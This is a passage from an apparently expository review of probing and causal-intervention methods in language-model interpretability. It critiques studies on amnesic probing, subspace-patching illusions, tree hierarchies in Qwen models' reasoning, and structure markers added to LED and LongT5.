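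In the two-number example, the average hidden state is (1, 1) when *y* = 1 and (−1, −1) when *y* = −1, so the direction between them is (1, 1). Deleting that direction turns every hidden state into (0, 0), which removes both copies. In general, mean projection gives both groups the same average. Because cross-entropy loss is convex, a linear probe trained with it then can't achieve a lower loss than a constant guess on the data used to compute the averages. Deleting a probe's own direction doesn't have this effect, because that direction also depends on the noise in each number. With three heading depths, there are three averages, and deleting two directions is enough to make them equal.

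*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated amnesic probing with three deletion methods: iterative nullspace projection, mean projection, and LEACE, which is designed to remove all linear information about a property while changing the hidden states as little as possible. With iterative nullspace projection, random deletions did more damage than the targeted one in two of three cases. This never happened with mean projection or LEACE, and performance also recovered better with these methods when the researchers gave the correct labels back. Jiang didn't try either method, so we don't know how much of the loss in those experiments came from other information in the deleted directions.

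*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) combines the two things a researcher wants from an intervention into one score. Completeness, *C*, measures how fully it changes the target property. Selectivity, *S*, measures how little it disturbs other properties, which is a different sense from Hewitt and Liang's. The score is

reliability = 2*CS* / (*C* + *S*)

An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity but zero completeness and reliability. Deleting one probe direction may come close to doing nothing.

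### Interventions that create their own effect

Instead of deleting a direction, a researcher can replace its value with the value from another input. This can go wrong in the opposite way, by changing the model's output through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network. It turns a number *x* into the hidden vector (*x*, 0, *x*) and computes

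output = 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃

so the output is always *x*. Nothing reads the first hidden number. The second could affect the output but is always zero, which Makelov and colleagues call dormant. Only the third carries the input to the output.

Now suppose a researcher runs the network on *x* = 1 and replaces the value along the direction (1, 1, 0) with its value for *x* = 5. The hidden vector changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is exactly the output we would expect if the network stored its input along that direction, but the direction leaves out the third number, the only one that normally affects the output. The value along the direction differs between the two inputs only because the first number does, and the output doesn't depend on the first number. Replacing that value also changes the second number from 0 to 2, which changes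 the output.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. In their example, Mary and John go to a store, John gives a bottle of milk to someone, and the model has to supply the name "Mary". They swapped activations between sentences that gave the two names in opposite orders and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for "Mary". Replacing the whole activation of one multi-layer perceptron slightly increased the preference, by 8%. Replacing it only along a single direction, which an optimiser had chosen, reduced the preference by 46.7%.

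To explain this, they split the direction into two parts. The perceptron maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation have no effect on anything later. Swapping only the part in those dimensions had no effect, as expected, and swapping only the rest reduced the preference by 13.5%. Most of the original effect therefore came from combining the two. A direction in the hidden states after the same layer passed this check. Its effect was 140.7% in full and 127.5% without the unread part. An effect above 100% means that the preference is reversed on average. Makelov and colleagues consider hidden states, which most probing studies use, less prone to the problem.

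*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that the definition is too broad, because intuitively correct explanations can also count as illusions under it. The paper attributes the practical examples to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The tiny network partly supports the objection to the definition, since Makelov and colleagues themselves point out that rotating its hidden space makes the supposedly false direction the true one, and vice versa. Even so, comparing the effect of a single direction with that of the whole activation takes little compute, and a researcher should be suspicious if the direction's effect is much larger.

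### Trees in a model's reasoning

Dawes and colleagues tried to show that a language model uses a hierarchy that can be decoded from it. They gave six models from the Qwen family, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, drawings of small binary trees with randomly numbered nodes. The models had to write out the shortest path from one node to another, or through three nodes in turn. The best model, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, got 88.5% of the paths exactly right.

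Dawes and colleagues collected the hidden state at each node in the model's final answer and reduced it to the ten directions with the most variance. They then trained a distance probe like Hewitt and Manning's, but with plain instead of squared distances, and a separate linear regression to predict a node's depth. Both did better than probes trained after shuffling the tree's nodes. The distance probe worked better on correct answers than on wrong ones and transferred well from trees with two levels below the root to trees with three or four.

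The distance probe could score well by measuring distance in the text rather than in the tree, because a shortest path moves one link at a time. If the answer is "5 2 0 3", then nodes 5 and 3 are three places apart in the text and three links apart in the tree. The two distances match exactly in the half of the examples with only two named nodes, and differ in the others only where the path doubles back. A probe that measured text distance would also do better on correct answers, where the match holds, and transfer to deeper trees. The shuffled-node baseline can't rule this out, because shuffling destroys the match. The paper shows striking plots in which repeated visits to a node lie close together, but Dawes and colleagues chose these examples for their quality. A better test would score the probe only on pairs of nodes for which the two distances differ.

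The evidence for depth is weak. The best correlation between predicted and actual depth was 0.42 across all models and 0.37 for the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, so the probe accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in depth. On deeper trees, the correlation was 0.2 to 0.3.

To test whether the model uses the hierarchy, Dawes and colleagues deleted six directions, five from the distance probe and one from the depth probe, and had the model solve the problems again. Accuracy fell much more than when they deleted six random directions. Deleting the six highest-variance directions of the model's reasoning text lowered accuracy about as much as deleting the probe directions, and deleting the six highest-variance directions at the node tokens lowered it more.

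These baselines don't establish whether the damage is related to hierarchy. The probes had access to only the ten directions with the most variance at the node tokens, which together account for about 90% of that variance. The deleted directions were therefore bound to be important, whereas six random directions out of thousands contain almost no variance. A fairer baseline would delete six random directions from within the same ten.

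Dawes and colleagues don't report refitting the probes after the deletion, and their results suggest that the hierarchy would still have been decodable. The probes improved substantially when they kept 50 directions instead of ten, so much of the signal lay outside the part they could delete. They argue that the extra directions affect the model less, because deletion changed its output probabilities less when the probes could use more directions. But the change could equally have been smaller because the new probes relied on directions with less variance. The experiment shows that the model is sensitive to the six directions, but it doesn't pass the refitting check.

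The results on more realistic tasks are mixed. For mathematical word problems, another language model labelled which earlier steps each solution step depended on. Correlations for distance were only 0.29 for the reasoning model and 0.26 for a chat model. Those for depth were 0.49 and 0.52, higher than on the artificial trees, perhaps because later steps tend to be deeper and a probe can estimate depth from position. The reasoning model lost 5.5% of its correct answers when the distance directions were deleted and 2.7% when random directions were deleted, a difference of about ten questions. The effect was much clearer in the chat model, which lost 33.8%, compared with 6.2% for random directions.

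On questions about the common ancestor of two nodes in a tree, the model kept 17 of its 33 correct answers after the deletion and 24 after a random deletion. But the deletion also corrected 16 wrong answers, so accuracy didn't change.

### When a representation begins to matter

The evidence that models use the structure is better for character counts in fixed-width text, which are a simpler case. Gurnee et al. and Todd et al. both disrupted line breaking by deleting the count from fully trained models. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (Chaudhari, ICML 2026) tracks the effect of the same kind of deletion during training, using a small transformer trained to predict line breaks in synthetic fixed-width text. Early in training, deleting the subspace for the character count had no effect. A curve representing the count emerged later, at about the time the model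 began to place line breaks accurately. As the curve approached its final shape, the deletion increasingly raised the model's loss and suppressed its line-break predictions.

The effect grows, as we would expect if the model came to rely on the count. The lack of an early effect is less informative, because deleting the count can't impair the placement of line breaks before the model has learned to place them. It would be more interesting to find a period when a probe could already read the count but deleting it did no harm, since this would show that the count became decodable before the model started to use it.

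A similar experiment on headings would need a behaviour that depends on depth. For example, one could have a model continue a Markdown document and measure whether it gives the next heading the right number of hash signs. There would be good evidence that the model uses heading depth if deleting that information from its representations damaged these predictions much more than random deletions did, didn't affect predictions of ordinary words, and left a fresh probe scoring at chance. None of the cited studies has tried this.

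### Adding structure to the input

Buchmann and colleagues tested whether giving models more structural information improved their performance on useful tasks. They gave LED and LongT5 either the markers and embeddings for type or depth from their probing experiments, or only the same separator before every element. After further training, the models answered questions about computational linguistics papers and classified the outcomes of clinical trials. For both tasks, they also had to pick out the paragraphs that contained the evidence. The table gives F1 scores averaged over three runs.

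| Task | Model | Nothing added | Separators only | Best of eight other versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, answers | LED | 36.80 | 37.35 | 39.08 |
| Papers, evidence | LED | 42.05 | 42.54 | 44.64 |
| Trials, classification | LED | 74.30 | 75.17 | 76.49 |
| Trials, evidence | LED | 61.55 | 66.81 | 67.07 |
| Papers, answers | LongT5 | 45.89 | 45.54 | 46.76 |
| Papers, evidence | LongT5 | 52.09 | 54.12 | 56.14 |
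| Trials, classification | LongT5 | 81.54 | 81.08 | 81.42 |
| Trials, evidence | LongT5 | 70.39 | 75.92 | 77.23 |

The largest gains are on evidence from clinical trials, but they have little to do with hierarchy. For LED, plain separators account for 5.26 of the 5.52 points gained, probably because the evidence classifier uses the hidden state of each paragraph's first token. Adding a separator makes that token the same special token every time, instead of an ordinary word such as "The", and the model can learn to use it as a summary. Embeddings for type or depth, which don't add a token, lowered LED's score slightly when used alone. On the questions about papers, separators gave LED only about a fifth of the gain, so type and depth may have helped there. But the last column shows the best of eight versions on the test set, which somewhat overstates the improvement.

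Adding structure also raised the probing scores, in some cases to nearly 100%, because the input then contained the label. Buchmann and colleagues correlated each of the seven probing scores with each of the four task scores for both models, which gave 56 correlations. They marked those with *p* < 0.05 as significant and concluded that better representations of structure led to the better task performance.

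The paper reports no correction for the number of tests. With 56 tests at the 0.05 level and no real relationships, about three would be significant by chance. At least 13 were, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Each correlation seems to use 30 points, from ten versions of a model with three runs each, and must exceed about 0.36 to be significant. A Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests, would raise that threshold to about 0.57. Only a few correlations are that high, including 0.65 between LongT5's scores on parent predecessor and on evidence from clinical trials.

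Even this is too generous, because the 30 points aren't independent. The three runs of each version started from the same further-trained model and share one probing score, so there are only ten probing scores. With ten independent points, a single correlation would have to exceed 0.63 to be statistically significant before any correction, although averaging the runs would probably also strengthen the correlations somewhat.

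For LongT5, 13 of the 14 correlations between probe scores and performance on question answering and trial classification are negative, with the lowest at −0.31. None is significant, so they don't show that representing structure hurts performance. Buchmann and colleagues suggest that LongT5 needs added structure less on these tasks, which rely on its decoder, whereas the probes and the evidence task use its encoder.

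The positive correlations don't show that the models use what the probes read, either. An added token can make elements easier to probe and also give the evidence classifier a better token to read from. Both scores would then rise even if the model ignored the structure itself. Buchmann and colleagues also measured the two scores on different copies of each model, one trained further on the probing papers and another on the documents for each task. A more direct test would be to take a model trained with depth markers and give it false ones, for instance by swapping the markers of sections and subsections. If its answers didn't get worse, that would be strong evidence that the model doesn't rely on the depths the markers supply.
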